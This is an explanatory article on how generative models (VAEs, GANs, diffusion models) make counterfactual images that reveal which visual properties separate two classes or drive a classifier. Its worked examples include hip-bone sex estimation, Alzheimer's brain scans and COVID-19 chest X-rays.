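# Showing what separates two image classes by changing one latent feature at a time

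## How changing one latent feature reveals a class difference

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and gives a score for each of several classes, such as cat and dog or healthy and diseased. The classifier score can be a probability or a logit, the value before the network converts it to a probability. These networks often classify well, but they don't output reasons for their scores. Their inputs are many thousands of pixels, and a single pixel means nothing to a person. Someone who asks what separates two classes wants an answer in terms of visual properties that people can name, such as ear shape or cell size.

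One way to get that answer is to use a second network, a generative model. Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and its decoder turns the list back into an image that resembles the original. If a latent feature controls one visual property, changing it while holding the others fixed produces a decoded image that differs only in that property. Changing the feature in steps, from low values to high, is called a latent traversal, which *Variational views for self-supervised learning in radio astronomy* (2026) describes as still widely used. Running the classifier on the decoded images then shows whether the property affects its output. An image edited for this purpose is called a counterfactual image.

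Small adjustments to the pixels can change a classifier's output directly, but *Explaining in Style* (2021), the paper that introduced the StylEx system, points out that people usually cannot interpret them. Replacing the cat with a photograph of some dog also changes the output, but it doesn't show which difference was responsible, because everything in the picture changes at once. The generative model is used to make edits that are large enough to see and confined to one property.

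### Three kinds of generative model

In a variational autoencoder (VAE), encoder and decoder train together. For each image the encoder gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every latent feature, and during training the decoder receives a value drawn at random from that bell curve. Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, set out the objective, a lower bound on the log-probability that the model assigns to the data. With a weight β added, training makes this quantity as large as possible, averaged over the images:

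$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] \;-\; \beta \, D_{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here x is the image, z is the list of latent features, q(z|x) is the set of bell curves the encoder gives for x, and p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to x given z. The prior p(z) is a fixed reference distribution, normally a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for each latent feature. The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when decoded images match the originals. The KL (Kullback–Leibler divergence) term measures how far the encoder's output for this image differs from the prior. For a single latent feature, it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). When μ = 0 and σ = 1, this is zero and the feature carries no information about the image. When μ = 2 and σ = 0.5, it is about 2.3.

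Without the KL term, the encoder could assign each image its own narrow region far from the others, which *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls a "fractured" latent space. Traversals would not work in such a space because they pass through the values between those regions.

At β = 1 the formula is the ordinary VAE objective. Raising β above 1 gives the β-VAE, which penalizes the encoder more for departing from the prior. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) treat each latent feature as a noisy channel and the KL term as an upper limit on the information that passes through it. When little information can pass, the loss is lowest if similar images have similar codes. They hypothesize that it is also lowest if properties that contribute differently to the reconstruction have separate latent features. They trained models on pictures of a single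 blurred spot on a black background, varying only its horizontal and vertical position. The ordinary VAE spread the two positions over four latent features, and in places a small change in the code made the spot jump or produced two spots. The β-VAE, with β = 150, used two latent features, and small changes in the code moved the spot by small amounts. Such a code, in which each latent feature controls one visual property and leaves the others unchanged, is called disentangled.

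A high β makes reconstructions less detailed. *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) shows that the KL term, averaged over the data, splits into the information that the code holds about the image and the distance between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. β multiplies both. Penalising the distance pushes the latent features towards independence of one another, which helps disentanglement, but penalising the information makes reconstructions worse. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* (2022) compared values of β from 1 to 20 on images of digits, and the reconstructed digits were unidentifiable at 20. The spots were fine at β = 150, so a good value for one data set is little guide to a good value for another. If the classes differ in a fine detail that the decoder no longer reproduces, no traversal will show that difference.

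A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its decoder, usually called the generator, against a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that an image is real. With G for the generator and D for the discriminator, training adjusts D to raise, and G to lower, the average of log D(x) over real images plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in the ideal case training settles where generated images have the same distribution as real ones and D outputs one half for every image. This isn't guaranteed for actual networks, because the proof depends on convexity, which, according to *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), neural networks lack. Kingma and Welling describe GANs and VAEs as complementary: GAN images look better, but GANs tend to miss parts of the data, while VAEs produce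 more dispersed samples and fit the data better by the likelihood criterion.

A plain GAN has no encoder, so to edit a real photograph one must first find latent features that reproduce it, which is called inversion. *Image Inversion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts GAN inversion methods into three groups: training an encoder, which is fast; searching for the best latent features for each image, which is slower but more accurate; and refining an encoder's initial guess. If no latent features reproduce an image, the generator may be unable to model the image or some of its properties, according to *Inverting The Generator Of A Generative Adversarial Network (II)* (2018). For example, a generator that cannot produce lesions is no help in testing whether a classifier responds to them.

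A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps until an image remains. The images are very good, but the model has no obvious short list of numbers to edit. Schaerf (2024), in *Reflections on Disentanglement and the Latent Space*, observes that every denoising step has its own latent space, and that the internal layer researchers usually study holds 1,280 × 8 × 8 = 81,920 numbers, against about 512 in a typical GAN. Those numbers are also tied to positions in the image. Some researchers have still found meaningful directions in that layer, though Schaerf reports that codes for colours mirrored human colour similarity in a GAN but not in diffusion models. One remedy is to train a separate encoder whose compact code steers the denoising, with the diffusion model as the decoder.

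### The procedure step by step

Given a trained classifier and a trained encoder and decoder, the analysis goes as follows.

1. Encode an image x to obtain its latent features z. With a VAE, use the means.
2. Decode z unchanged. The result, x′, is the reconstruction.
3. Change one latent feature by a chosen number of standard deviations and leave the rest alone.
4. Decode the changed code to obtain the edited image.
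5. Subtract x′ from the edited image, pixel by pixel. Wherever the result differs from zero, the latent feature has changed the picture.
6. Run the classifier on both decoded images and subtract the score of x′ from the score of the edited image.
7. Repeat for every latent feature, upwards and downwards, over many images.
8. Average the score changes for each latent feature and rank the latent features by the size of the average.

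Measuring steps in standard deviations makes them comparable across latent features, so a move of two should be a sizeable but ordinary change in any of them. In a VAE, the prior sets the standard deviation at about 1. For other models, the analyst encodes many images and measures it. Burgess and colleagues varied latent features from −3 to 3. Fewer than three in a thousand values of a standard bell curve fall outside that range, so the decoder was trained on very few codes beyond it, and odd images are to be expected there.

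Averaging over many images is necessary because a classifier's response to an edit depends on the rest of the picture. Closing an open mouth may change the score for a frontal portrait but not for a profile. Averages can also hide effects, such as a change that raises the score in half the images and lowers it in the other half. StylEx handles a related case by discarding any latent feature whose average effect goes in the same direction whether the feature is increased or decreased. The ranking identifies latent features only by number, so if feature 17 comes first, a person has to look at the traversals and difference images to decide that it represents muzzle length.

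### An invented example with cats and dogs

Suppose a generative model of pet photographs has three latent features, and that its code is disentangled: z₁ controls the length of the muzzle, z₂ how far the mouth is open, z₃ the background. A classifier gives the probability that the animal is a dog. It takes pixels as input and has no access to the latent features, but one can describe what happens when decoder and classifier run one after the other. Let that be

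log-odds of dog = −0.8 + 1.1 z₁ + 0.1 z₂ + 0 z₃

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of dog divided by the probability of cat. With two classes they serve as the logit. A log-odds value L corresponds to a probability of 1/(1 + e^−L). Take an image whose latent features are all zero and add 2 to each in turn.

| Edit | Log-odds of dog | Probability of dog |
|---|---|---|
| None (reconstruction) | −0.8 | 0.31 |
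| z₁ + 2: longer muzzle | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| z₂ + 2: mouth more open | −0.6 | 0.35 |
| z₃ + 2: different background | −0.8 | 0.31 |

Lengthening the muzzle changes the prediction from cat to dog. Opening the mouth changes the prediction slightly, and changing the background (z₃) has no effect, although its difference image would be the most striking of the three because most of the frame changes. The size of a visual change doesn't determine its effect on the classifier, so the procedure needs to subtract both the images and the classifier's outputs.

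*Explaining in Style* ranks features by their effect on logits, which is usually better than ranking by probabilities. Suppose the classifier already gives another picture a 0.97 probability of dog. Adding 2 to z₁ raises the log-odds by 2.2, as before, but the probability rises by less than 0.03 because it is already close to 1. An average of the changes in probability would therefore depend heavily on how many borderline pictures were in the sample.

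### The reconstruction gap

So far the comparison has been between two decoded images. Comparing the edited image with the original photograph could mix the effect of the edit with the effect of decoding, because the decoder never reproduces the photograph exactly. It blurs fur, loses whiskers and smooths the background, and the classifier may respond to those losses. The reconstruction gap is the difference between the classifier's score for an image and its score for the unedited reconstruction of that image.

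Suppose the original photograph scores 0.45 for dog, its reconstruction scores 0.31, and the edited image, with the mouth opened, scores 0.35. The edited image scores 0.10 lower than the photograph, so opening the mouth appears to lower the dog score. But it scores 0.04 higher than the reconstruction, and this increase is the true effect of the edit, because the two decoded images have lost much the same information and differ only in z₂.

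*Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), which describes a method for explaining classifiers of chest X-rays, found such gaps by scoring images for each disease before and after passing them through the autoencoder without any edit. The predictions were often lower afterward. The autoencoder seemed to remove some of what had caused the high predictions, so the signs of disease that one would want to study may be missing from both decoded images. Comparing the edited image with the reconstruction keeps the gap out of the measured change but cannot restore what the decoder has dropped, so a large gap is still a warning.

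*Explaining in Style* prints a ranking algorithm that subtracts the score of the original image instead of the score of its reconstruction. For each image, this shifts every latent feature's effect by the difference between those two scores, so the order of the raw effects stays the same. Results that depend on an effect's sign, or on whether it passes a fixed threshold, can still be wrong. StylEx reduces this error by training the generator to keep the two scores close.

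### When one latent feature moves two properties

The example assumed a disentangled code. Now suppose that most of the dogs in the training photographs stood on grass and most of the cats sat indoors. Muzzle length and background are then correlated in the data, and the model may well have learnt a single latent feature, u, that controls both, so raising u by 1 raises each by one unit.

Adding 2 to u raises the example classifier's score from 0.31 to 0.80, as before, and the decoded picture shows a longer muzzle on a greener background. We know from the formula that the muzzle raised the score, but a real analyst has no formula. A classifier with a weight of 1.1 on background and none on muzzle would give the same two scores for the same two pictures, so the analyst can't tell from the traversal whether the network responds to the animal's face or to the background.

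Entanglement can also make an effect vanish. If a classifier has a weight of 1.1 on muzzle length and −1.1 on background, adding 2 to u leaves the score at 0.31, and u drops to the bottom of the ranking even though the classifier responds strongly to both properties that u controls.

Models do learn entangled codes. *Disentangling Variational Autoencoders* shows a traversal of one latent feature in which an 8 became a 6 at one end and a 3 at the other. The feature changed the digit itself rather than a single property of the stroke, such as slant or thickness. Using it to explain what separates a 3 from an 8 would amount to showing an example of each. A higher β makes entanglement less likely, but training on unlabelled images cannot by itself guarantee a disentangled code.

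### What a heatmap leaves out

The usual alternative is a heatmap, a map of the image regions that most affect a classifier's output. Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) explain the common methods in *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*. Grad-CAM takes the activation maps of a late layer in the classifier, which are coarse grids that record where the layer responds. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the maps up, keeps only the positive values and enlarges the result to the size of the image. The heatmap is blurry because the grids are coarse. Occlusion instead covers one patch of the image at a time and records how much the predicted probability changes.

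For the cat in the example, a good heatmap would highlight the area around the muzzle. It would not show whether the classifier responds to the muzzle's length, its colour, the whiskers or the open mouth just below, or whether a longer muzzle makes "dog" more or less likely. Lang and Mosseri (2022), in *Introducing StylEx*, make this objection to Grad-CAM. *Explaining in Style* adds that a heatmap cannot mark some properties, such as size and colour, because they have no particular place in the image. A traversal shows the change itself and its direction, and its difference image also shows the location.

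Heatmaps keep some advantages. Grad-CAM needs only the classifier, runs quickly and works on the original photograph, so there is no reconstruction gap. Munroe and colleagues note that generative models can be hard to train and need a lot of computing power. With occlusion, an image with a grey square in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the classifier may be reacting to the oddness of the square. A good decoder should reduce this problem, but decoded images can also be odd, and checking whether an edit is faithful to what the classifier uses requires separate tests.

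### How the classes differ, and what the classifier uses

How cats and dogs differ in a collection of photographs is a separate question from which differences a particular classifier relies on. The same latent features can help answer both questions, but each requires different evidence.

Finding out how the classes differ requires labelled images and an encoder, but no classifier. The encoder converts every cat and dog image into latent features, and the values of each feature are then compared between the classes. If the dogs were mostly outdoors, the background feature z₃ might average −0.7 for the cats and 0.7 for the dogs, a difference of 1.4 standard deviations. Background would then be a real difference between the classes in this collection, but also a confounder, a property that correlates with the class in the data without being part of what defines it. The classifier in the example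 nevertheless gives background a weight of zero, perhaps because its training images were different or because the muzzle was enough to tell the classes apart.

Finding out what the classifier uses requires both the edits and the score changes. A classifier that does well on a set of test images must respond to some difference between the classes in those images, but not necessarily to every difference, and when several properties occur together it may rely on just one. It may also rely on something that was true only of its training images. If every dog in them wore a collar, the classifier may score a cat with a collar as a dog. Traversing a collar feature would expose this, but the result would not be evidence that dogs in general wear collars more than cats do.

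Lang and Mosseri state that their method "explains a classifier, not reality", but earlier in the same article they suggest that a viewer of the cat and dog edits could conclude that "dogs are more likely to have their mouth open than cats". The edits show only that opening the mouth in a picture moves this classifier's score towards dog. Finding out whether the dogs in the collection have their mouths open more often than the cats requires counting open mouths in the labelled photographs.

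## Hip bones, brain scans and chest X-rays: separating the class from everything else

The simplest way to tie latent features to a class difference is to reserve part of the code for the class when training the generative model. The rest of the code, called the remainder here, holds everything else that varies between images, such as a person's build. Changing the class part and decoding the result gives a picture of the same individual in the other class. *Variational Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2025) notes that only a few VAE methods for combining data from several conditions explicitly try to separate shared from condition-specific components. In the three systems below, the class part is a plain label for hip bones, a grid of several hundred numbers for brain scans, and a code shaped by an existing classifier for chest X-rays.

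### Building a code around a label

Forensic scientists and anthropologists often determine the sex of a skeleton from the hip bone, usually by assessing its features by hand. In *Disentangled representations*, Zou, Faisan and colleagues (2023) trained a VAE to show the differences between male and female hip bones. They used 752 CT scans from the University Hospital of Saint-Étienne, 470 of men and 282 of women. The average age was about 66 in both groups.

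The model works on surface meshes instead of images. Zou and colleagues aligned all the scans to a common space, averaged them, and covered the hip bone in the average scan with a mesh of about 5,000 points. They then mapped those points back onto each person's scan, so a given point marks the same anatomical spot on every bone. Finally, they shifted, rotated and rescaled each mesh to fit the average one. The rescaling, which they call debatable, removes overall size, so the model can show how the bones differ in shape between the sexes but not whether one sex has larger bones.

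Let x be the mesh, y the sex, and z a list of 16 other latent features. The model assumes that

$$p(x, y, z) = p(x|y, z)\,p(y)\,p(z)$$

Here p(y) is one half for each sex, p(z) is the usual VAE prior, and p(x|y, z) is a bell curve centred on the mesh that the decoder produces from y and z. Because p(y) and p(z) are separate factors, sex and the 16 features are independent in the model, so z should contain no information about sex. Training favours this because the decoder already receives the label, and storing sex in z as well would raise the KL term without improving the reconstruction.

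How strongly training favours it depends on v, the variance of the bell curve around the decoded mesh. The reconstruction term divides the squared error by 2v, so a larger v gives the KL term more relative weight, much as a larger β does. Zou and colleagues found that small values of v separated sex poorly from the other features, and that raising v did not increase the reconstruction error.

The encoder has two factors of its own:

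$$q(y, z|x) = q(y|x)\,q(z|x, y)$$

One network estimates the sex from the mesh, and another computes z from the mesh and the sex. Because the labels are known during training, the ordinary VAE objective does not train the sex-estimating network. Zou and colleagues therefore added a classification term to train it.

They use body height to explain why the encoder for z needs the label. A height of 160 cm is about average for a woman but short for a man, so if z is to describe height independently of sex, a woman of that height needs a higher z than a man of that height. Suppose that women average 160 cm and men 174 cm, with a standard deviation of 7 cm in both groups (the numbers are invented). The woman then has z = 0 and the man z = −2. Decoding her z with the male label gives 174 cm, the average height for a man. An encoder given only height would have to assign both people the same z.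 That z would simply encode height, so the decoder could ignore the label, and switching the label would leave the height at 160 cm instead of showing the difference between the sexes.

### Switching the label

To turn a man's hip bone into a woman's, or the reverse, the procedure is:

1. Compute z from the mesh and its true label, using the means.
2. Replace the label with the other sex and leave z alone.
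3. Decode the changed code.

Skipping step 2 gives the same-sex reconstruction, the control. In a forensic case the true sex is unknown, so step 1 uses the encoder's estimate instead, but the user can still decode both a male and a female version.

Zou and colleagues divided the bones into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until every bone had been in a test set. To judge the decoded bones, they trained a separate classifier, C, on the original meshes.

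| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of the encoder's sex estimate | 99.59% |
| Opposite-sex reconstructions that C assigned to the new sex | 99.10% |
| Same-sex reconstructions that C assigned to the original sex | 100% |
| Mean distance between the original and the same-sex reconstruction | 1.647 mm |

The encoder misclassified three of the 752 bones. Reported accuracies for earlier methods, which rely on manual measurements, range from 97% to over 99% on other collections, so the classification itself was relatively easy.

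The 99.10% is close to a flip rate (the share of images whose predicted class changes after the edit), because C made only three errors on the originals. About seven bones failed the test. Zou and colleagues chose v and the weight of the classification term to maximise this same success rate on bones held back from training, so the 99.10% comes from a model tuned for the task.

A decoder that ignored z and produced the same typical female bone for every man would also have a high flip rate, since C would classify that bone as female every time. The reconstruction error makes this unlikely, because it is slightly lower than the 1.728 mm of an ordinary VAE, which has no label and relies on its latent features alone. But that error only covers reconstructions that keep the person's sex. Nobody can scan the same man as a woman, so there is no original to compare the switched bone with.

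The ordinary VAE also shows the reconstruction gap. C classified only 97.17% of its reconstructions correctly, so decoding had removed or altered some of what C used. The 100% in the table is partly due to the decoder being given the true label. When the decoder was given the encoder's estimate instead, the figure was 99.59%.

### Which parts of the bone changed

Zou and colleagues measured how far each point moved and averaged the distances over the test bones. The changes matched what anatomists know. The subpubic angle, at the front of the pelvis below the pubic bones, was wider in the female versions. The obturator foramen, a large opening in the lower part of the bone, was oval in a male example and triangular in its female version. Other changes appeared in the greater sciatic notch at the back, the pelvic inlet (the upper opening of the birth canal) and the symphysis (the joint between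 the pubic bones). Most of the expected differences were usually easy to see, but some switched bones lacked one or more of them.

The iliac crest, the upper rim of the hip bone, shows why the control matters. The model reconstructed it badly, mainly because the scan alignment had large errors there for some people. Someone comparing a man's original bone with his female version would see a large difference at the crest and might mistake it for a sex difference. The male and female reconstructions differ much less from each other there than either does from the original, as expected, because the crest varies little between the sexes compared with other parts of the bone.

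Anatomists could confirm these differences because they had already described them. An unfamiliar difference in the switched bones would need to be confirmed by measuring real bones.

### Six misclassified bones

The encoder's sex estimate was wrong for three bones, and C was wrong for three others. Zou and colleagues compared each of the six with its male and female reconstructions to see whether a user could have caught the mistake.

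C had classified one man's bone as female. The male reconstruction of the bone closely matched the original in the regions that differ between the sexes, and the female reconstruction did not, so a user would have reason to question the classifier. The same was true of two more of the six bones. The iliac crest was reconstructed especially poorly in all three cases, and Zou and colleagues suggest that its shape may have caused the errors.

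Two other bones had both male and female characteristics. One belonged to a woman whom the encoder had classified as a man. Her subpubic angle matched the female reconstruction, but her pelvic inlet matched the male one. Here the user has reason to doubt the classification but can't determine the sex from the comparison.

The last bone came from a man, but the encoder had classified it as female. The male reconstruction had a slightly narrower subpubic angle than the original, which suggests that his angle was unusually wide for a man. The bone otherwise looked more male than female.

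The researchers made these readings on six bones and knew the right answers, so the readings don't show how well a forensic practitioner would do. Another experiment gives some evidence that the comparison is informative. Zou and colleagues subtracted each bone's male and female reconstructions from the original and trained a new classifier on the two differences. It classified every bone correctly, and when they deleted part of each mesh to imitate bone fragments, it did better than the other classifiers they tried.

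### The sexes differ in one way, the classifier may work in another

Zou and colleagues say that their method reveals differences between the classes, while a heatmap gives information about the classifier. They computed heatmaps for C from the gradient of its output with respect to each point's coordinates. The important points lay all over the bone, the maps differed greatly from person to person, and retraining the network produced different maps.

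They illustrate a possible reason with a bone reduced to four measurements. Because the two sides mirror each other, x₁ is always close to −x₂, and x₃ is close to −x₄. Only x₃ and x₄ differ between the sexes, with x₃ positive in women and negative in men. One classifier might predict "female" whenever x₃ − x₄ is positive. Another might take x₃ when x₁ is negative and −x₄ otherwise, add x₁ + x₂, and predict "female" if the total is positive. Both are accurate, because x₁ + x₂ is nearly zero in real bones and adding it hardly changes any decision. But the second classifier's gradient is as large for x₁ and x₂ as for whichever of x₃ or −x₄ it used, so its heatmap also marks two places where men and women are the same.

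That heatmap is correct about the second classifier, which does respond to x₁ and x₂ and could be misled by a lopsided bone. The scattered heatmaps for C may also describe C accurately. The label switch gives a clearer picture partly because it addresses an easier question, how the sexes differ. It makes the edit without using C, so the iliac crest's role in the misclassifications is a guess. Testing that guess would require changing only the crest and running the classifier again.

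### Brain scans: replacing the label with a code

A label such as "Alzheimer's disease" has only two values, but the disease affects people's brains in different ways. *ICAM* (Bass, da Silva and colleagues, 2020) therefore lets the class part vary among images with the same label. For three-dimensional MRI scans, this part is a grid of 8 × 10 × 8 = 640 numbers. One encoder produces the grid, and a classification layer predicts the class from it, which encourages the encoder to put class information there. A second encoder produces the remainder. An additional network is trained to predict the class from the remainder, and the second encoder is trained to make that prediction fail.

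The decoder can combine one person's remainder with another person's class part. If there is only one scan, ICAM draws class parts at random from the prior until the classification layer assigns one to the opposite class. It then decodes that class part with the person's own remainder. Repeating this process produces several versions of the same brain. Their average difference from the scan shows the typical change, and their variance shows where the change could take different forms.

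ICAM computes its difference map by subtracting the original scan rather than its reconstruction, so reconstruction errors can enter the map. Training penalizes the map's total magnitude, which should limit these errors. Class information can also leak into the part of the code meant for everything else. That part stays fixed when the class is switched, so the difference map misses whatever leaked. This happened in early versions, which stored the class part as a one-dimensional list, and using a sufficiently large grid instead helped.

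Diagnosis, unlike sex, can change between two scans of the same person. Bass and colleagues used the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, which includes people scanned before and after they progressed from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's disease. For each of 61 test subjects, they subtracted one scan from the other to map the actual change. They compared this map with each method's map using normalised cross-correlation, where 1 is a perfect match. The methods included VA-GAN, an earlier system that translates scans from Alzheimer's to mild impairment without a latent code, and integrated gradients, a heatmap method that adds up gradients along the path from a blank image to the scan.

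| Method | Alzheimer's to mild impairment | Mild impairment to Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.360 | 0.354 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.321 | 0.461 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.378 | 0.404 |
| VA-GAN | 0.653 | not available |
| ICAM | 0.683 | 0.652 |

Bass and colleagues conclude that the generative methods find the effects of the disease better than the heatmaps do, and the gap is large. ICAM's lead over VA-GAN is only 0.03, while the standard deviations across subjects are about 0.10 and 0.14. The comparison also favoured the generative models, because Bass and colleagues selected them by their correlation scores on another 61 pairs of scans but selected the heatmap classifier by its accuracy. More importantly, a classifier that relied only on the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, would have a correct heatmap and still score badly against a map of all the disease's effects.

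The correlation uses the absolute values of the difference maps, so it measures agreement on where a brain changes but not on whether tissue grows or shrinks there. Subtracting two scans is also an imperfect standard. Both ICAM and VA-GAN marked some shrinkage of the hippocampus that did not appear in the real difference map. Bass and colleagues attribute this partly to measurement noise, such as movement in the scanner.

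Bass and colleagues added artificial lesions to healthy brain slices, always in two regions and at random in six others. ICAM's maps correlated with the true lesions at 0.435 when it removed them and at 0.332 when it added them. Adding should be harder, because a healthy slice contains no clue to which of the six random regions should be affected. Many different pictures of the same brain with the disease would be correct, but the data set contains only one.

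In a follow-up paper, *ICAM-reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2021) tested whether translated scans really change class. Using scans from the UK Biobank health study, they trained an independent classifier to distinguish people aged 45–60 from people aged 70–80. It classified as young 93.8% of real young brains, 82.2% of the old brains that ICAM had made young, and 12.2% of those that VA-GAN had. VA-GAN mostly changes brightness, whereas ICAM can also change shape, for example by shrinking the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces inside the brain. Although the two experiments used different data, together they suggest that a difference map can mark roughly the right places even when the edit that produced it doesn't change the class.

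ICAM-reg adds a layer that predicts a continuous value, such as age, from the class part, and it also allows comparisons within a class. For two people aged 47, it predicted ages of 49 and 56. Translating between their scans showed larger ventricles and a smaller hippocampus and cortex in the person with the higher prediction. With a two-valued label, both people would count as young and no difference would show. On a much smaller set of newborns' scans, the maps were noisier and so harder to interpret.

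### Chest X-rays: letting the classifier define the class part

Dravid and Katsaggelos wanted to explain a particular classifier, one that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with about 75% accuracy. In *Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Latent Traversal* (Dravid and Katsaggelos, 2021), they describe a GAN whose generator takes two lists of numbers. The list z₁ is for the structure of the lungs and z₂ is for signs of COVID. For a negative image z₂ is all zeros, and for a positive image it is a random draw from a bell curve, because healthy lungs can develop the disease in many ways. The generator trains against a discriminator as usual, but it also receives feedback from the classifier, which stays fixed. The feedback adds

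$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_c(y\,|\,G(z_1, z_2))\big]$$

to the quantity that the generator minimises, where y is the intended class and p_c the classifier's probability for it. The generator therefore gains by producing images that the classifier assigns to the intended class.

The GAN has no encoder, so explaining a positive X-ray starts with a search for values of z₁ and z₂ that reproduce both its pixels and its classifier score. Setting z₂ to zero turns the reconstruction into a negative image with the same z₁. Multiplying z₂ by steadily larger numbers, starting from zero, moves the image from negative to positive, and the COVID probability rose at every step.

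As a test, Dravid and Katsaggelos generated 1,000 sets of lungs, each in one negative and three positive versions. The classifier assigned the intended class to 91.15% of the images. This result is less striking than their comparison with 50% for random guessing suggests, because labeling every image positive would have matched the intended class 75% of the time.

*medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to brain tumours. The classifiers agreed with the generator on 93.7% of generated X-rays and 99.2% of generated brain scans, but classified only 75.0% and 85.2% of real images correctly. The generated images are thus clearer examples, by the classifier's criteria, than real patients' images are. This makes them useful for finding out what the classifier responds to, but risky for learning about the disease. Dravid and colleagues warn that the images are subject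 to the classifier's biases and errors.

They also tested the locations that medXGAN marked. They replaced the pixels that changed most between the positive and negative versions with the image's average brightness, and did the same for the pixels that Grad-CAM marked. On X-rays, the probability of COVID fell by 0.91 with medXGAN's pixels and 0.83 with Grad-CAM's. On brain scans, the probability of a tumour fell by 0.97 and 0.89 respectively. This supports medXGAN's choice of pixels, though images with grey areas are unusual, a weakness this test shares with occlusion.

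It is less certain that z₁ holds only anatomy and z₂ only disease. Dravid and colleagues argue from information theory that the classifier's feedback makes the intended class recoverable from the image. But z₂ can still change other things, so a difference image may include changes that don't affect the classifier's output. Likewise, z₁ can hold a sign of disease that the classifier doesn't use, because the feedback doesn't train the generator to keep it out. That sign can then remain when z₂ is set to zero.

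The method also depends on the search finding a good reconstruction. Repeated searches from different starting points gave very similar images, but reconstructions of unusual scans, such as heavily zoomed ones, lost many details.

### One switch changes every class-related property

Switching the sex of a hip bone changes the subpubic angle, the obturator foramen, the sciatic notch and the pelvic inlet together. If C then gives a different answer, we can't tell which change was responsible, or whether C needed all of them. In *Capturing Label Characteristics in VAEs*, Joy, Schmon and colleagues (2020) raise a related objection to putting labels directly into the code. A "smile" label can only be on or off, so it can't make a face smile slightly more, and it offers only one version of the smile when many are possible. The details of how a particular person smiles end up mixed with everything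 else in the rest of the code. Zou and colleagues accept much of this in *Joint Disentanglement of Labels and Their Features with VAE* (2022), and write that these details may even be lost.

ICAM and medXGAN allow gradual changes and more than one version of a disease, but they change the class part as a whole. ICAM draws new values for all 640 numbers, and a traversal in medXGAN's X-ray model scales all ten numbers in z₂ by the same factor. Neither procedure changes one property at a time and measures the effect on the classifier score.

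For the woman with a female subpubic angle and a male pelvic inlet, switching the label can produce a more typical female or male bone, but it can't show whether the inlet led the network to classify her as male. Testing that requires changing the inlet without changing the angle, so the class part needs a separate latent feature for each.

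## Digits, line drawings and synthetic skin images with known class differences

It is hard to check whether a model has found a separate latent feature for each class difference in images of bones or brains, because nobody has a complete list of those differences. Researchers have therefore tested such models on images where they know at least some of the differences, either because they wrote the rule that separates the classes or because the classes are familiar, like the digits 3 and 8.

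### Latent features that should move the classifier

O'Shaughnessy, Canal and colleagues (2020), in *Generative causal explanations of black-box classifiers*, start from a finished classifier and train a VAE to explain it. They divide the latent features into causal features, c, which should change the classifier's output, and a remainder, r. The method requires the classifier's probabilities and gradients, but no labels for visual properties. Training makes the following quantity as large as possible:

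$$I(c; Y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{D}$$

Y is the class that the classifier outputs. The data-fidelity term 𝒟 measures how well the decoded images match the data, and λ is its weight. For a VAE, 𝒟 is the ordinary VAE objective. I(c; Y) is the mutual information between c and Y, the amount by which knowing c reduces uncertainty about Y:

$$I(c; Y) = H(Y) - \mathbb{E}_{c}\big[H(Y|c)\big]$$

H is the entropy, −Σ p log p over the classes. If a classifier outputs 3 and 8 equally often, H(Y) is 0.69 with natural logarithms. If fixing c always makes one of the two digits 95% probable, the entropy falls to 0.20, so the mutual information is 0.49. A feature that controls only slant leaves both digits at 50%, so its mutual information is zero.

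To estimate this during training, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues drew 100 values of c and combined each with 25 random remainders. They decoded each combination, ran the classifier on the resulting images and averaged its probabilities for each value of c. Like averaged score changes, this estimate can miss a feature that pushes half the images towards 3 and the other half towards 8. Conditioning on r, which they analyse in an appendix, would avoid this problem.

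The objective does not directly penalise r for changing the classifier's output, but it discourages this indirectly. If c and r are independent, the information they each give about Y cannot total more than H(Y), so when c accounts for nearly all of H(Y), r can give little information about Y.

### The causal reading and its assumptions

Mutual information normally measures association, not causation. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues justify a causal reading with a graph in which arrows run from c and r to the image, and from the image to Y. No arrow leads into c or r, so no outside factor influences both c and Y. Y therefore has the same distribution whether c is set to a value or observed to have it. In this graph, mutual information equals information flow, an established measure of causal influence.

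The arrows are accurate for decoded images, because the decoder computes the image from the code and the classifier computes its output from the image. Independence between the latent features is less certain, because the VAE prior favours it but does not guarantee it for the codes of real images. If two properties occur together in the data, drawing their latent features independently produces combinations that the data do not contain.

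The causal claim also applies to a latent feature, not to a property a person has named. An entangled feature combines several properties, so changing it can change the score without showing which property was responsible. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues say the causal interpretation depends on their modelling decisions. Their Y is the classifier's output rather than the true class, so the method addresses what the classifier uses, not how the classes differ.

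### A classifier with a provable answer

In the simplest test, the right answer follows from a formula. The data points x come from a standard normal distribution in several dimensions, and the classifier's probability for class 1 is σ(aᵀx), where σ is an S-shaped function. Only movement along the direction a changes this probability. The decoder is linear, so changing a latent feature moves the data point in a fixed direction.

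O'Shaughnessy and colleagues prove that, with one causal feature and any λ above zero, the objective is largest when the causal feature moves x along the direction a and every other feature moves x perpendicular to it. The best solution therefore recovers exactly what the classifier uses. The proof assumes uncorrelated data and does not show whether training a neural network reaches this solution.

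With a slightly harder classifier, the causal features can fail to separate. This classifier gives a high probability only when x lies far enough along both of two perpendicular directions, a₁ and a₂. Ideally, each direction would have its own causal feature, but when λ is small, both features point along the diagonal between a₁ and a₂, where the output changes fastest. A larger λ makes them point in different directions, because two features that point the same way represent the data badly. Two latent features can therefore both have a large effect on the classifier without controlling different properties.

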